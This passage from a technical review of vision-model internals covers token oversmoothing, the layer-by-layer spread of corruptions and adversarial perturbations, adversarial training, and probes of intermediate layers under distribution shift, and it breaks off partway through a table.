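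This shows that attention with a skip connection need not oversmooth. However, the argument assumes an unlimited number of layers with the same attention and weights, and it leaves out feedforward networks and layer normalization.

Dovonon and colleagues therefore also measured trained models. A ViT-Tiny trained on CIFAR-100 became less smooth with depth by all three definitions. Four larger models trained on ImageNet moved towards oversmoothing, although effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer ones. Attention raised the average cosine similarity between tokens in all four, layer normalization lowered it in three, and the feedforward networks had mixed effects. The CIFAR-100 model is a counterexample to the older account, but the ImageNet models fit that account better than the paper's overall message suggests.

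The researchers then trained models with restricted eigenvalues of H. On CIFAR-100, the tokens became more or less alike as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, the restriction hardly affected cosine similarity and only somewhat changed the effective rank of later layers. One possible reason is that layer normalization can have negative learned weights, which reverse the effect of H.

### The late rise in token similarity

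Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured three ViTs on ImageNet's validation images. The measure was the average cosine similarity between all pairs of patch tokens in an image:

| Point in the network | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches before position vectors | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| After adding position vectors | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
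| After block 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| After block 3 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Three blocks before the end | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| After the last block | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Similarity between patches drops at the start, stays fairly low for most of the network and climbs in the last few blocks. Krishna Kumar calls these phases the cliff, the plateau and the climb. The position vectors cause the initial drop, since they differ from patch to patch. Unlike the tokens in the two-token example, the patches do not converge steadily.

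Krishna Kumar bases the three phases on a centered version of the measure, which first subtracts each image's average token. This removes what the patches have in common. The remaining vectors add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average cosine for 196 patches is always −1/195, or about −0.005, however alike the original tokens were. In ViT-B, the centered values stay close to this minimum, between −0.004 and 0.014 in every block. In ViT-S, they peak at 0.08 in the middle of the network and fall to 0.01 at the end. Only ViT-L has a clear late rise, to about 0.11. For the two smaller models, the evidence for a rise comes from the uncentered values in the table, but a component common to every token of every image would raise those values without making the patches any harder to tell apart.

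Even the highest value, 0.69, corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees, so the patches are far from identical. If the classifier reads only the CLS token, the last value that can affect ViT-B's prediction is 0.46, after block 11.

A patch token also loses its original content well before the tokens become alike. Krishna Kumar trained linear decoders to reconstruct each patch's initial embedding from its own token, and scored them from 0 (no better than guessing zeros) to 1 (perfect). In ViT-S, the score fell from 0.66 after the first block to 0.06 after the ninth, when token similarity was still 0.25. Low similarity therefore does not mean the tokens still hold a recoverable copy of the image.

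As the patches become more alike, they attend less to the CLS token. Krishna Kumar treats attention as a random walk, in which a walker moves from one token to another with a probability equal to the attention weight. The share of time the walker spends at the CLS token falls from 50% in ViT-B's first block to 0.4% in its last, slightly below the 0.5% that each of the 197 tokens would get if the time were divided equally. The share falls to 1.8% in ViT-S and 1.0% in ViT-L.

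Krishna Kumar concludes that trained ViTs bypass the CLS token and rely on a consensus among patches. However, the walk tracks information flowing from the CLS token to other tokens, not the reverse. Over the last three blocks of ViT-S, the accuracy of a linear probe on the CLS token rose from 46% to 79%, so the token was gaining information about the class even as less information flowed from it to the patches. The removal experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues also counts against a late consensus, because it showed that late attention between patches was largely unnecessary.

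### What happens without skip connections

In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) trained 48 small ViTs on CIFAR-10, half with skip connections and half without. The models had three, six or nine blocks, with eight runs for each combination of depth and skip connections.

| Blocks | Test accuracy with skips | Test accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.2% | 68.0% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 62.8% |
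| 9 | 77.2% | 49.2% |

In the nine-block models without skip connections, average effective rank fell from 39.7 after the first block to 11.3 after the seventh, then recovered slightly to 13.5. With skip connections, it rose from 57.7 to 77.2 by the sixth block and ended at 75.1. The direction of these changes fits the theory, but Gowda and Mittal appear to have computed rank across many images rather than across the patches within each image. A low rank could therefore mean that different images had become alike, so this is only indirect evidence about patches.

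Two of the eight nine-block runs without skip connections collapsed to rank one and stayed at chance accuracy, 10%. Since all eight runs averaged 49.2%, the other six averaged about 62%, nearly the same as the six-block models. Most of the apparent drop in accuracy from six blocks to nine therefore comes from the two runs that never learned the task.

Both runs were already stuck at low rank a quarter of the way through training. In a much larger set of experiments on fully connected networks, Gowda and Mittal found that every network that ended at rank one was already at rank one by the end of the first epoch. They describe this kind of collapse as a failure to escape an early state. None of the 24 ViTs with skip connections collapsed this way.

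The collapse to rank one is thus a failure of training, and it is easy to notice because the network never works. Krishna Kumar measured the late rise in similarity in networks that classify well, so the failed runs are not evidence that a trained ViT loses information in its last blocks.

### More similar tokens can go with higher accuracy

Zhang and Papyan built ViTs that can smooth their tokens more directly. In some attention heads, they replaced each token's weighted average with the token minus that average. In the two-token example, this difference is 0.5 for the token 3 and −0.5 for the token 1. Subtracting the differences from the tokens moves them closer together, to 2.5 and 1.5, while adding them moves the tokens apart, to 3.5 and 0.5. The mean stays at 2 either way. Training determines whether the differences are added or subtracted.

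Training mostly favored smoothing. The more of these heads a ViT-B had, the more steeply its token similarity rose with depth. On CIFAR-100, using the new kind for all twelve heads in each block raised average accuracy over three runs from 75.1% to 77.0%. On ImageNet, the smoothest model, with all twelve, reached 82.3%, compared with 81.5% for the ordinary model and 82.7% for the one with three.

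Patches can share a lot without harm when the task is to name the main object in a picture, but segmentation needs a label for every part of the picture. For a smaller ViT trained without labels, Zhang and Papyan found that the segmentation score rose from 30.3 to 32.1 when three of the six heads were the new kind, but was 30.0 when all six were.

Their ordinary ViT-B kept low token similarity in every layer, unlike the ViT-B that Krishna Kumar measured. Since the two models are about the same size, the late rise in similarity probably depends on how a model was trained or where in the block one measures it, and is not a fixed property of the architecture.

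### Token similarity and errors under shift

Smoothing could help or hurt on a damaged image. If noise is independent in each patch, averaging cancels part of it. Averaging two patches with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reduces the noise in each token by about a fifth, but it also halves the difference between the patches. This helps if both patches show the same object and hurts if the network needs to tell them apart. In a 2023 analysis of graph networks that Zhang and Papyan cite, smoothing is likewise considered harmful only when mixing outweighs noise removal. Averaging does not reduce a disturbance that shifts every patch equally, as a uniform change in brightness roughly does.

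The closest experimental evidence comes from *PIDformer* (Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues, 2024), which modified DeiT so that every attention layer restores some of the detail that smoothing has removed. Each layer measures the gap between its value vectors and those of the first layer, then adds back a combination of the current gap, the sum of past gaps and the latest change in the gap. The modified model had much lower token similarity, especially in later layers. Its error on ImageNet-C, measured relative to AlexNet's, fell from 71.2 to 68.4. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, rose from 32.8% to 34.9%.

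These gains do not show that similar tokens cause errors under shift. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 72.2% to 73.1%, so part of the improvement may come from a better classifier. The feedback also gives later layers direct access to information from early layers, which could help for reasons unrelated to smoothing. Zhang and Papyan improved clean accuracy with a change that made tokens more alike, so lower similarity does not reliably indicate a better model.

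*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) addresses corruption through attention maps instead. It observes that many tokens attend to the same few patches and suggests this may make attention fragile when the image is damaged. It adds a training penalty when different tokens have similar attention weights, and reports that attention maps then change less under corruption. The penalty may well reduce smoothing, because identical attention weights would give every token the same average, but similar attention weights are not the same as similar tokens.

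No known study directly tests whether token similarity predicts errors on shifted images. Such a test would have to measure similarity on the corrupted images and compare correctly and incorrectly classified images at the same severity. Otherwise, similarity and the error rate could rise together only because stronger corruption increases both.

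## How a disturbed input travels through the layers

Class compression and token smoothing both happen on clean images. Their effect on a damaged image depends on what reaches the late layers, which depends on how much each earlier layer widens or narrows the gap between clean and damaged activations.

### Gains that multiply

A layer's gain, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer l has gain K_l, the drift after L layers satisfies

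‖h_L(x′) − h_L(x)‖ ≤ K₁ · K₂ · … · K_L · ‖x′ − x‖

where x is the clean image and x′ the damaged one. Because the gains multiply, small departures from 1 matter in a deep network. Twelve layers with a gain of 1.1 can multiply a disturbance by up to 3.1. Twelve layers with a gain of 0.95 leave at most 54% of it.

A residual block outputs h + F(h), where F stands for its layers. If F has a gain k below 1, then

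(1 − k) ‖h′ − h‖ ≤ ‖[h′ + F(h′)] − [h + F(h)]‖ ≤ (1 + k) ‖h′ − h‖

With k = 0.1, one block multiplies the disturbance by between 0.9 and 1.1, and twelve blocks multiply it by between 0.28 and 3.1. The upper limit never falls below 1 because the skip connection passes on the whole disturbance. A block can shrink a disturbance only if F cancels part of it. For example, F(h) = −0.05h multiplies every disturbance by 0.95, although the upper limit for this F is 1.05.

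The bound limits absolute distance, but relative drift also depends on the size of the clean activations. If twelve layers multiply the size of the disturbance by 3.1 and the size of the clean activations by 4, relative drift falls by about a fifth.

### Why direction matters as well as size

The product of gains usually overstates how much a disturbance grows, often by a lot. Each gain describes the worst pair of inputs for its layer, and multiplying the gains assumes that the same disturbance is the worst case for every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a gain of 2, so the bound allows a fourfold increase, but the two layers together leave every disturbance unchanged.

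Successive layers can also stretch the same direction. Suppose activations have 100 directions, and each of twelve layers multiplies the same one by 1.5 and the other 99 by 0.9. A disturbance entirely along the stretched direction grows about 130-fold, the most the bound allows. Random noise spread evenly over all 100 directions first shrinks, to 80% of its original size after three layers, because most of it lies along directions that shrink. But the small part along the stretched direction keeps growing, and by the sixth layer the total is larger than it was at the start. After twelve layers it has grown 13-fold. A disturbance can therefore look harmless in the early layers and large in the late ones even though every layer applies the same scaling.

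An attacker can disturb a network much more than random noise of the same size does. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so random noise typically has only about 1/388 of its length along any one direction, while an attacker can put the whole change along a direction to which the network is sensitive.

Whether a disturbance causes an error also depends on its direction. In the toy example used earlier, the sign of the second number gives the class. Adding 1.5 to the first number of the clean activation (2, 1) gives (3.5, 1), which the fixed readout still classifies correctly. Subtracting 1.5 from the second number instead gives (2, −0.5), which it misclassifies.

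### Adversarial changes in a vision transformer

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed adversarial changes through a twelve-block ViT-B/16. They slightly altered five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes so that each image's final embedding would match that of an unrelated target image. For each of the 500 pairs of clean and altered images, they computed the cosine similarity between the two CLS tokens after every block.

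The similarity was high in blocks 0 to 2, declined gradually in blocks 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in blocks 9 to 11. In those last blocks, the altered image's CLS token also became more similar to the target's.

The design of the experiment guarantees part of this pattern. The change had to be small in the image and large in the final embedding, so the similarity had to fall somewhere in between. The CLS token also starts out identical for every image, and Raghu and colleagues found that it changes little in the first half of a ViT. Even two unrelated images would therefore have fairly similar CLS tokens early on.

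The patch tokens are better evidence that the early effects are slight, because they differ between images from the start. In blocks 0 to 2, 80% to 100% of patch vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean counterparts. The feedforward networks' outputs began to diverge in the middle blocks, and the attention outputs diverged strongly in the last blocks.

The residual stream stayed more similar than either of these, even late in the network. Islam and colleagues suggest that the skip connections preserve some of the original input. Geometry also contributes. Suppose the clean and altered images share a residual vector of length 10, and a block adds a vector of length 1 to each, with the two additions at right angles to each other and to the shared vector. The additions have a cosine of 0, but the sums have a cosine of 0.99. Low similarity between a block's outputs may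 therefore change the stream passed to later blocks only slightly.

The researchers also looked for individual units that matter for the altered image but not for the clean one. They scored each unit by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that unit. Among the top 2% of units for each patch, the share that mattered only for the altered image peaked at 60–70% in the late blocks, then fell sharply in the last one or two. The CLS token was still moving away from its clean counterpart in those final blocks, so which layer is most affected depends on the measure.

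Islam and colleagues conclude that the changes behind a misclassification are already present in latent form early in the network. They scaled down the activations of the units they had identified, without retraining the network, and report 77.8% accuracy on adversarial images. This is evidence that those units help carry the disturbance, which a similarity curve alone could not establish. The result applies to the kinds of attack they tested, and an attacker who knew about the scaling could look for a change to the image that avoids those units.

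### Adversarial changes in CNNs

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar profile in CNNs in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. They used Wide ResNets (ResNets with more maps per layer) on CIFAR-10, and ordinary ResNets on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two small subsets of ImageNet. The attacks could change each color value by at most 8 of 255 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on the other two.

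In networks with ordinary training, CKA between the activations for clean and attacked images fell to nearly zero by the final layer. On ImageNette and ImageWoof, however, the attacks barely affected activations in up to the first third of the layers.

High CKA is weak evidence for that description, because changes along directions with little variance hardly affect CKA, and an attacker can use those directions. In the example with 100 directions, the attacker's disturbance is small in the early layers because it has not yet grown, and those layers do not remove it.

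### Noise, fog and other corruptions

Nobody tailors a common corruption to the network, so a late effect is not built into the test. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured how corruptions affect a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each feature (the map that one filter produces), they computed

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − x̂‖

where x and x̂ are the clean and corrupted images, and z and ẑ the feature's values on them. D is the gain that the corruption actually experiences between the pixels and that feature, whereas the product of layer gains only gives an upper limit. The researchers call a feature robust if D is below a chosen threshold.

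The share of robust features fell steadily with depth under Gaussian noise, fog, and other corruptions in the benchmark. However, the formula as written does not divide by the size of the clean activation, so a layer with larger activations would have fewer robust features even if its relative drift were no greater.

To test whether the stable features matter, Yang and colleagues ranked the channels in the network's first stage, the stem, by their average D. They kept either the most stable half or the least stable half, set the other half to zero, and trained a linear classifier on clean images at each of several later depths. At every depth tested, keeping the stable half led to a smaller drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, so instability in the stem affects later layers too. However, they compared only the size of the drop, which can also be smaller because a network is less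 accurate on clean images.

### Noise during training

Networks can also encounter noise during training. In *Are all layers created equal*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) trained ResNets and Swin transformers on CIFAR-10 with either wrong labels or corrupted images. Their results describe what layers learn from bad data, not how a trained network processes a disturbed test image.

In networks trained on clean data, neural collapse increased with depth, meaning that classes became tighter and better separated. The last layers contributed most. In ResNets with 50 or more layers, the middle layers added little on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 95.55% with 50 layers and 95.58% with both 101 and 152.

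For the noisy data, they divided the class spread on clean data by the class spread on the noisy data that the network had learned from:

memorization ratio = NC1(clean) / NC1(noisy)

NC1 is a version of the collapse ratio described earlier, so lower values mean tighter clusters. If NC1 is 0.4 on clean data and 0.2 on noisy data, the clean-to-noisy ratio is 2. The network then clusters its noisy training set more tightly than the clean data, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as memorization.

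With wrong labels, the ratio rose with depth in ResNets and exceeded 1 in their last layers, but it stayed below 1 in every layer of Swin. In the early layers, the accuracy of linear probes on clean test images hardly depended on how many labels were wrong, but in the late layers it varied widely. The layers that contribute most to separating the classes are therefore also the most vulnerable to wrong labels.

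When the training images were corrupted, the ratio fell over the early layers and then rose again. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that early layers filter out some of the noise and later layers memorize what is left.

The effect of adding layers depended on the kind of noise:

| Training data | Deeper ResNets | Deeper Swin transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | less accurate on clean images | more accurate on clean images |
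| Corrupted images | slightly more accurate on clean images | less accurate on clean images |

Transformers are more robust to memorization only when the labels are wrong, a limit the paper's summary omits. For corrupted images, the researchers suggest that convolutions smooth out noise before it reaches later layers, whereas Swin has to find structure that the noise has partly destroyed. They did not test this explanation separately.

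### Agreement between separately trained networks

If late layers amplify whatever is peculiar to a network's training, two networks' activations on unfamiliar images should differ more in late layers than in early ones. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested CNNs with the same architecture but different random starting points. They rotated one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then computed the correlation between the two sets of activations.

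In the CNNs that Kapoor and colleagues tested, two ResNets and two VGGs, agreement between separately trained networks declined with depth even on ordinary images, though it stayed above 0.5. A flexible linear map aligned the networks only slightly better than a rotation did, so they conclude that separately trained networks arrange images in similar ways. Most of this agreement appeared within the first epoch, long before the networks reached their final accuracy.

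The researchers then used 17 sets of altered images that share 16 broad categories with ImageNet. Early layers agreed almost as well on these as on ordinary images, but agreement fell further in later layers. They report that the fall was proportional to the size of the shift. Agreement was also correlated with accuracy on the altered images, but only in the deeper layers.

Two networks can both drift far from their clean activations and still agree, if they move in the same way. Agreement can also fall because the altered images vary less in ways that both networks detect, so differences between the networks account for more of the variation. The result therefore shows that late layers' responses to unfamiliar images depend more on the individual network, but it does not establish how much those layers amplified the shift.

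Adversarial images made for one network often fool others. Cianfarani and colleagues made such images for one Wide ResNet and gave them to Wide ResNets of other widths, all with ordinary training. The other networks classified only 2–15% of the images correctly. Activations in the first network and each of the others were generally similar in early layers and less so towards the end.

Adversarial images made for networks trained to resist attacks transferred poorly to ordinary networks, which still classified 59–79% of them correctly. The activations of the two kinds of network on these images differed from just after the input onwards, and the paper attributes the poor transfer to this difference. But their activations were also very different on clean images, so the attack may not have caused the difference.

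### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attacks but less accurate on clean images. It replaces each training image with the worst altered version that the training procedure can find within a fixed limit, then adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet that Cianfarani and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 87.6% of clean test images and 44.2% of attacked ones, compared with 94.9% and 0% after ordinary training.

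Drift was much lower in the adversarially trained networks. Their activations for clean and attacked images were similar through most of the network and diverged only in about the last ten layers. Cianfarani and colleagues counted every convolution, normalization and activation function as a layer, so those ten layers include only the last few convolutions.

Adversarial training also reduced layer-to-layer change on clean images. The blocks of similar layers found in ordinary CNNs almost disappeared, and even distant layers were similar. The effect grew with stronger attacks during training, but widening the network changed it little. The researchers interpret this similarity as a lack of specialization between layers.

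*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) reports the opposite result using frame CKA, a variant designed to detect small-scale structure that ordinary CKA tends to miss. By this measure, adversarial training made activations vary more from layer to layer, and heavy data augmentation had a similar but weaker effect. Both findings can be true if adversarial training preserves the broad arrangement of images across layers while each layer changes how the network responds to small alterations. The layers would then still be specialized, but in a way that ordinary CKA does not detect.

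The reduction in drift does not seem to depend on training with labels. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also found it in contrastive learning, where a network learns similar representations for versions of the same image and dissimilar ones for different images. The paper also reports that networks are more robust when their clean and attacked activations are more similar, particularly near the end of the network.

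Low drift on training images may not carry over to new images. The Wide ResNet correctly classified 98.2% of attacked training images, more than twice the percentage for attacked test images. Its late layers kept changing after the loss on attacked validation images began to rise, but its early layers had already settled. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the overfitting happens mainly in the late layers.

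### Fine-tuning a vision transformer on blur

Training on ordinary corruptions can improve accuracy without an obvious change in drift. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet images. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although the corruptions were not designed to fool the network.

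Fine-tuning on mildly blurred images raised accuracy on 1,000 new blurred images from 0.649 to 0.725. Fine-tuning on moderate blur raised it to 0.744, and on strong blur to 0.753. The difference between moderate and strong blur could be chance in a sample this size, but the gain over the original model is too large for that. The original model already ranked the correct class in its top ten for 90.3% of the images, so for many images it ranked the correct class highly without putting it first. Fine-tuning raised the top-ten share only to 95.4%.

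Fine-tuning on blurred images barely changed accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean images also stayed about the same. What the model learned from blurred images was therefore fairly specific to blur.

Gao and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first block at which the correct class had the highest score. On average, this block came earlier in the fine-tuned models, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. Because the logit lens is a fixed readout, this result does not establish that the fine-tuned models extracted the class sooner.

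They also used sparse autoencoders trained on the second-to-last block to compare the features of clean and blurred images. The cosine similarities between the two sets of features had almost the same distribution in the original model as in the model fine-tuned on strong blur. They infer that the improvement may not come from a fundamental change in what the model represents.

That inference goes somewhat beyond the measurement, because the comparison matched features patch by patch, while the class prediction depends on the CLS token. Fine-tuning could change what the CLS token gathers while leaving the patch features mostly unchanged. It could also correct a small component of the disturbance that pointed towards the wrong class. Either change could improve accuracy while barely affecting the average similarity used to measure drift.

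### Stabilizing the first layers

Yang and colleagues intervened at the other end of the network, in the stem. Their method, also called Suppress and Diversify, selects stable filters there during the first few epochs of training. Its similarity term uses CKA by default to compare the stem's activations on a batch of clean images with its activations on copies corrupted by altered contrast and added noise. The term therefore measures drift at one layer, not similarity between successive layers or separate networks.

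The method scores each set of filters by combining this similarity with a term that favors later epochs, and saves the set with the best score. It then keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the others with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of that half. In the main experiments, these filters stay fixed for the rest of training.

On ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 32.9% to 34.8%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet fell from 69.2% to 68.6%. Across eight runs with different random seeds, ImageNet-C accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, always above the original model's. Selecting stable filters without adding the copies raised ImageNet-C accuracy to only 33.5%, so most of the gain came from the copies or from their combination with selection.

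Using plain distance (the sum of absolute differences) instead of CKA as the similarity measure raised accuracy to 36.8% on ImageNet-C but lowered it to 67.4% on clean images. One possible reason for the larger gain is that distance penalizes any movement of the activations, including rotations that CKA ignores but that could still disrupt later layers.

Yang and colleagues also applied the method at different depths, numbered from 1 for the stem to 9 for the deepest position:

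| Position in ResNet-18 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not applied | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| 1 | 68.6% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 33.0% |
| 7 | 67.7% | 32.1% |
| 9 | 66.5% | 30.6% |

They conclude that the network must refine features early, before unstable ones spread through it. The results fit that account, but they have another plausible explanation. The method fixes its filters after only a few epochs, and late layers take longer to learn than early ones, so freezing late filters that soon would hurt the network even on clean images. Clean accuracy did fall by 2.7 points at position 9, slightly more than the 2.3-point fall on ImageNet-C.

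A more stable stem also affected later layers. In a ResNet-50, the method raised CKA between clean and corrupted images at every depth measured, and error on ImageNet-C, relative to AlexNet's, fell from 76.7 to 72.4. In a ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet-100, relative error on the corresponding corruptions barely changed, from 76.2 to 76.1, although clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.3%.

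## Which layers keep usable information under shift

If a disturbance grows as it passes through a network, an earlier layer may represent a damaged image better than the last layer does. Researchers test this by fitting a probe to each layer and comparing the probes' accuracies. Three groups did so in 2025, and their results seem incompatible.

### Conflicting results

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) mainly studied language models, where a middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task. They also probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layers in a supervised ViT, DINOv2, and two models that learn by reconstructing hidden patches, BEiT and MAE. Only AIM did best in the middle. AIM is autoregressive, meaning it learns to predict each patch from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts words. Skean and colleagues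 concluded that middle layers owe their advantage to autoregressive training.

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found the same advantage in a model that is not autoregressive. The model has about 2 billion parameters and learned to match images and videos with text. Some of its middle layers rivaled a leading model on language tasks, such as answering questions about a picture, and others rivaled DINOv2 on spatial tasks, such as estimating depth. The best layer differed from task to task. Bolya and colleagues moved these features to the end of the network with further training.

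Uselis and Oh (*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, 2025) also found that earlier layers worked better, this time for classifying shifted images with CNNs and ViTs.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Skean and colleagues trained and tested their vision probes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Odonnat and colleagues point out that ImageNet was part of the models' pretraining data, so the models faced no shift. Bolya and colleagues changed the task, so their result concerns readouts retrained for new tasks, such as a depth readout trained on depth data. Unlike Skean, Bolya and their colleagues, Uselis and Oh systematically tested shifted images, using both fixed and retrained probes.

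### Classifiers on intermediate layers

Uselis and Oh froze published networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. They divided a ResNet into eight layers and treated each block of a ViT as a layer. The ResNet's eighth layer is the pooled activations that the network's own classifier takes as input. They compared the best earlier layer with the last one.

Uselis and Oh trained the probes on labeled shifted images in one version of the test, and in the other trained them only on the network's original training data and kept them fixed. They call the second version "zero-shot", but they still chose the best layer by its accuracy on labeled shifted images.

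Uselis and Oh tested noise and other corruptions using CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity. They also tested shifts in how common certain groups are. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare in the training data. A network can do well on average by using gender as a shortcut, so they reported accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, and MultiCelebA, which has several shortcuts, work the same way.

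The table gives the lead of the best earlier layer over the last one, in percentage points.

| Test data | Network | Probe retrained on shifted data | Probe fitted on original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 26.0 |
| MultiCelebA | ResNet-18 | 6.3 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 6.3 | 2 to 5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ViT | 1.3 | 2 to 5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-18 | 1.6 | 3 |
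| CIFAR-100-C | ViT | −0.2 | 1 |

On CelebA, the earlier layer's lead shrank from 26 points to about 1 when the probes learned from data with balanced groups. The last layer therefore still encoded hair color almost as readably as any other layer. The fixed readout failed because it had learned from data in which gender helped to predict hair color. This resembles the rotation in Shift A of the toy example more than the erased class in Shift B.

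On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, an earlier layer of the ResNet-18 beat the last layer by 6.3 points even with retrained probes, so the last layer had lost class information that a linear probe could still read from the earlier one. Most studies of class compression tested new classes, whereas CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images of familiar ones. Uselis and Oh also found that the ResNet-18 clustered corrupted images by class most tightly in its last layer. This clustering could have caused the loss if late layers grouped some noisy images with the wrong class, but Uselis and Oh did not show that it did.

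The ViTs lost much less. With retrained probes, the last layer trailed the best earlier layer by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100-C. The contrast was similar on colored digits, where the networks learned to tell high digits from low ones on images in which color predicted the answer better than shape did, and were then tested on images in which color was uninformative. With retrained probes, the best earlier layer led the last layer by 16.8 points in a ResNet and by 1.1 in a ViT. On digits without the shift, the last layer was best in both.

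The gains with fixed probes were small when the style of ImageNet pictures changed. They averaged about 2 points on silhouettes and on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, 0.9 on a set of difficult natural photographs, and 0.3 on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. For these sets, Uselis and Oh used the test images to pick the best layer, which could account for the smallest gains.

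Probes could also have been more accurate on earlier layers because those layers have more values. In the ResNet-18, the probe received 4,096 values at layer 6 but only 512 at layer 8, since Uselis and Oh did not average the maps. They therefore reduced every layer to its 512 main directions of variation and retrained the probes. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% at layer 6 and 69.9% at layer 8, so the difference in size was not the main cause. On the last layer, a probe with a hidden layer, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, did little better than a linear one (71.0% compared with 70.3%), so the missing information was apparently not just stored in a form that linear probes cannot read.

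Earlier layers also had an advantage when labels were scarce. On MultiCelebA, the best earlier layer led the last layer by 27 points when at most 3% of the available shifted data was used for retraining, compared with 6.3 points when all of it was used. The last layer can therefore contain the necessary information even if a probe needs many labeled examples to extract it.

### How sensitive each layer is to shift

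To explain these gains, Uselis and Oh measured how far test images lie from training images at each layer. For two sets of images A and B, they computed

dist(A, B) = mean ‖h(a) − h(b)‖², over all pairs of an image a from A and an image b from B

sens = |1 − dist(train, test) / dist(train, train)|

Here h is the layer's activation. A score of 0 means that test images are as far from training images as training images are from one another. Unlike relative drift, the score can be computed without a clean copy of each image.

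The score combines two effects. If v_train and v_test are the average squared distances of the two sets from their own centers, and m is the distance between the centers, the formula becomes

sens = |v_test + m² − v_train| / (2 v_train)

The score can be 0 even though the center has moved, because a drop in spread can cancel the movement. This happens when v_train = 4, v_test = 3 and m = 1. The score can also be high when the center hasn't moved. If a layer maps the training images close together, so that v_train is 0.5, but new images still have a spread of 2, the score is 1.5.

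For rare groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, the score was low in earlier layers and much higher in the last one. Uselis and Oh conclude that earlier layers are less sensitive to the shift, but the high score in the last layer is better evidence of memorization than of sensitivity to the shift. The shift in these datasets changes how common each group is, while the score compares training and test images within a single group. Images of blond men are the same kind of image in both sets, and the main difference is that the network has already trained on one set. Uselis and Oh also mention memorization as a possible reason for the last layer's poor results on rare groups.

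Corruptions allow a cleaner test, because neither the clean nor the corrupted copy has to come from the training set. For each number in a layer's activations, Uselis and Oh sorted its values on clean and on corrupted images into 40 bins and computed the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(bin) − Q(bin)|

P and Q are the shares of clean and corrupted images in each bin. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the average distance per layer was similar at all depths, though generally somewhat lower in earlier layers. Layers with higher averages tended to have lower accuracy. Like relative drift, the distance responds to movement whether or not information is lost. In the toy example, it would be 1 for the harmless rotation and only 0.5 for the shift that erases the class.

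### One vision transformer under growing shift

In March 2026, Odonnat and colleagues proposed that the amount of shift explains the conflicting results. They probed the CLS token of an 86-million-parameter ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, retraining the probes on each of eleven datasets, including five corruptions from CIFAR-10-C.

On flowers, the dataset judged closest to the pretraining data, the last layers did well. Compared with the middle layers, they did progressively worse on clean CIFAR-10, images with altered contrast, and images with speckle noise, in that order. Each probe was trained on the same type of data it was tested on, so a simple rotation of the features can't explain the decline. The CLS token in the late blocks had lost class information that a linear probe could still read from earlier blocks.

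Odonnat and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and fitted new probes. Accuracy now rose with depth, and the last layer was best again, even for speckle noise. The last layers of a ViT are therefore not inherently bad at processing noisy images. The result is weaker evidence that the shift in the images was why the last layer did worse before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also taught the network the new labels, and a network trained to separate ten classes at its output should separate them best there. One could isolate the effect of the noise by fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images, so that the network learns the same ten classes, and then probing it on noisy ones.

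### The parts of a transformer block

Most studies probe a transformer only at the end of each block. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points within it, in this order:

| Location | How the block computes it | Numbers per token | CIFAR-10 | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
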